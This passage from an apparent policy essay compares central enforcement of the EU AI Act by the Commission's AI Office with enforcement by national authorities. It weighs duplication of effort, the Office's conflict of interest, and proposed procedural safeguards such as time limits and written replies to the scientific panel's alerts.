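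The Commission has pressed the companies for answers, which reflects a broader view of its authority than some lawyers would take. In Flint, EPA Region 5 took a narrow view of its own authority. The Commission may want more turf, or it may be reading the Act in light of its purpose. Either motive would lead it to investigate the largest American developers, so its willingness to do so doesn't show which one it has.

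### One enforcer or 27

The case for central enforcement is strongest for the models themselves. A model behaves much the same in Lisbon and Helsinki, so separate national investigations would repeat the same work and might produce conflicting orders. Few people can test frontier models, and a small country would struggle to hire 40 of them. The Omnibus also justifies the AI Office's wider role by the need to supervise models and the systems built on them coherently.

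National authorities are better placed to notice harm. A medical device regulator knows how hospitals use a product and can tell a bad dose from a reasonable but unusual one. The Omnibus reflects this argument for sectors that already have specialised supervisors. National authorities also offer some protection if the Commission is slow or has mixed motives. The AI Office both promotes and polices European AI, and has recently invited European companies to present their products to a network of innovation centres. It might therefore be reluctant to conclude that a European company's model is dangerous.

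Giving every member state the power to restrict a model would be a drastic remedy, because one mistaken regulator could shut out a product that 26 others considered safe. A milder change would extend the four-month limit and duty to explain from requests about systems to requests about models, with a much shorter limit for emergencies. The Commission could also be required to answer the scientific panel's alerts in writing. Neither change would let anyone overrule the Commission, but a refusal would at least leave a record for a court or the European Parliament to examine.

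Central enforcement also relies on national authorities to pass on what they find. A national regulator that traces an injury to a model would have to give its findings to an office that could then announce the investigation and the fine. This gives the regulator a reason to hold back, like the police forces that were reluctant to help Europol. The AI Act requires national authorities to cooperate, which should help but does not remove that reason. Most high-risk rules have been postponed, so there is not yet enough experience to tell whether national authorities will share their findings.
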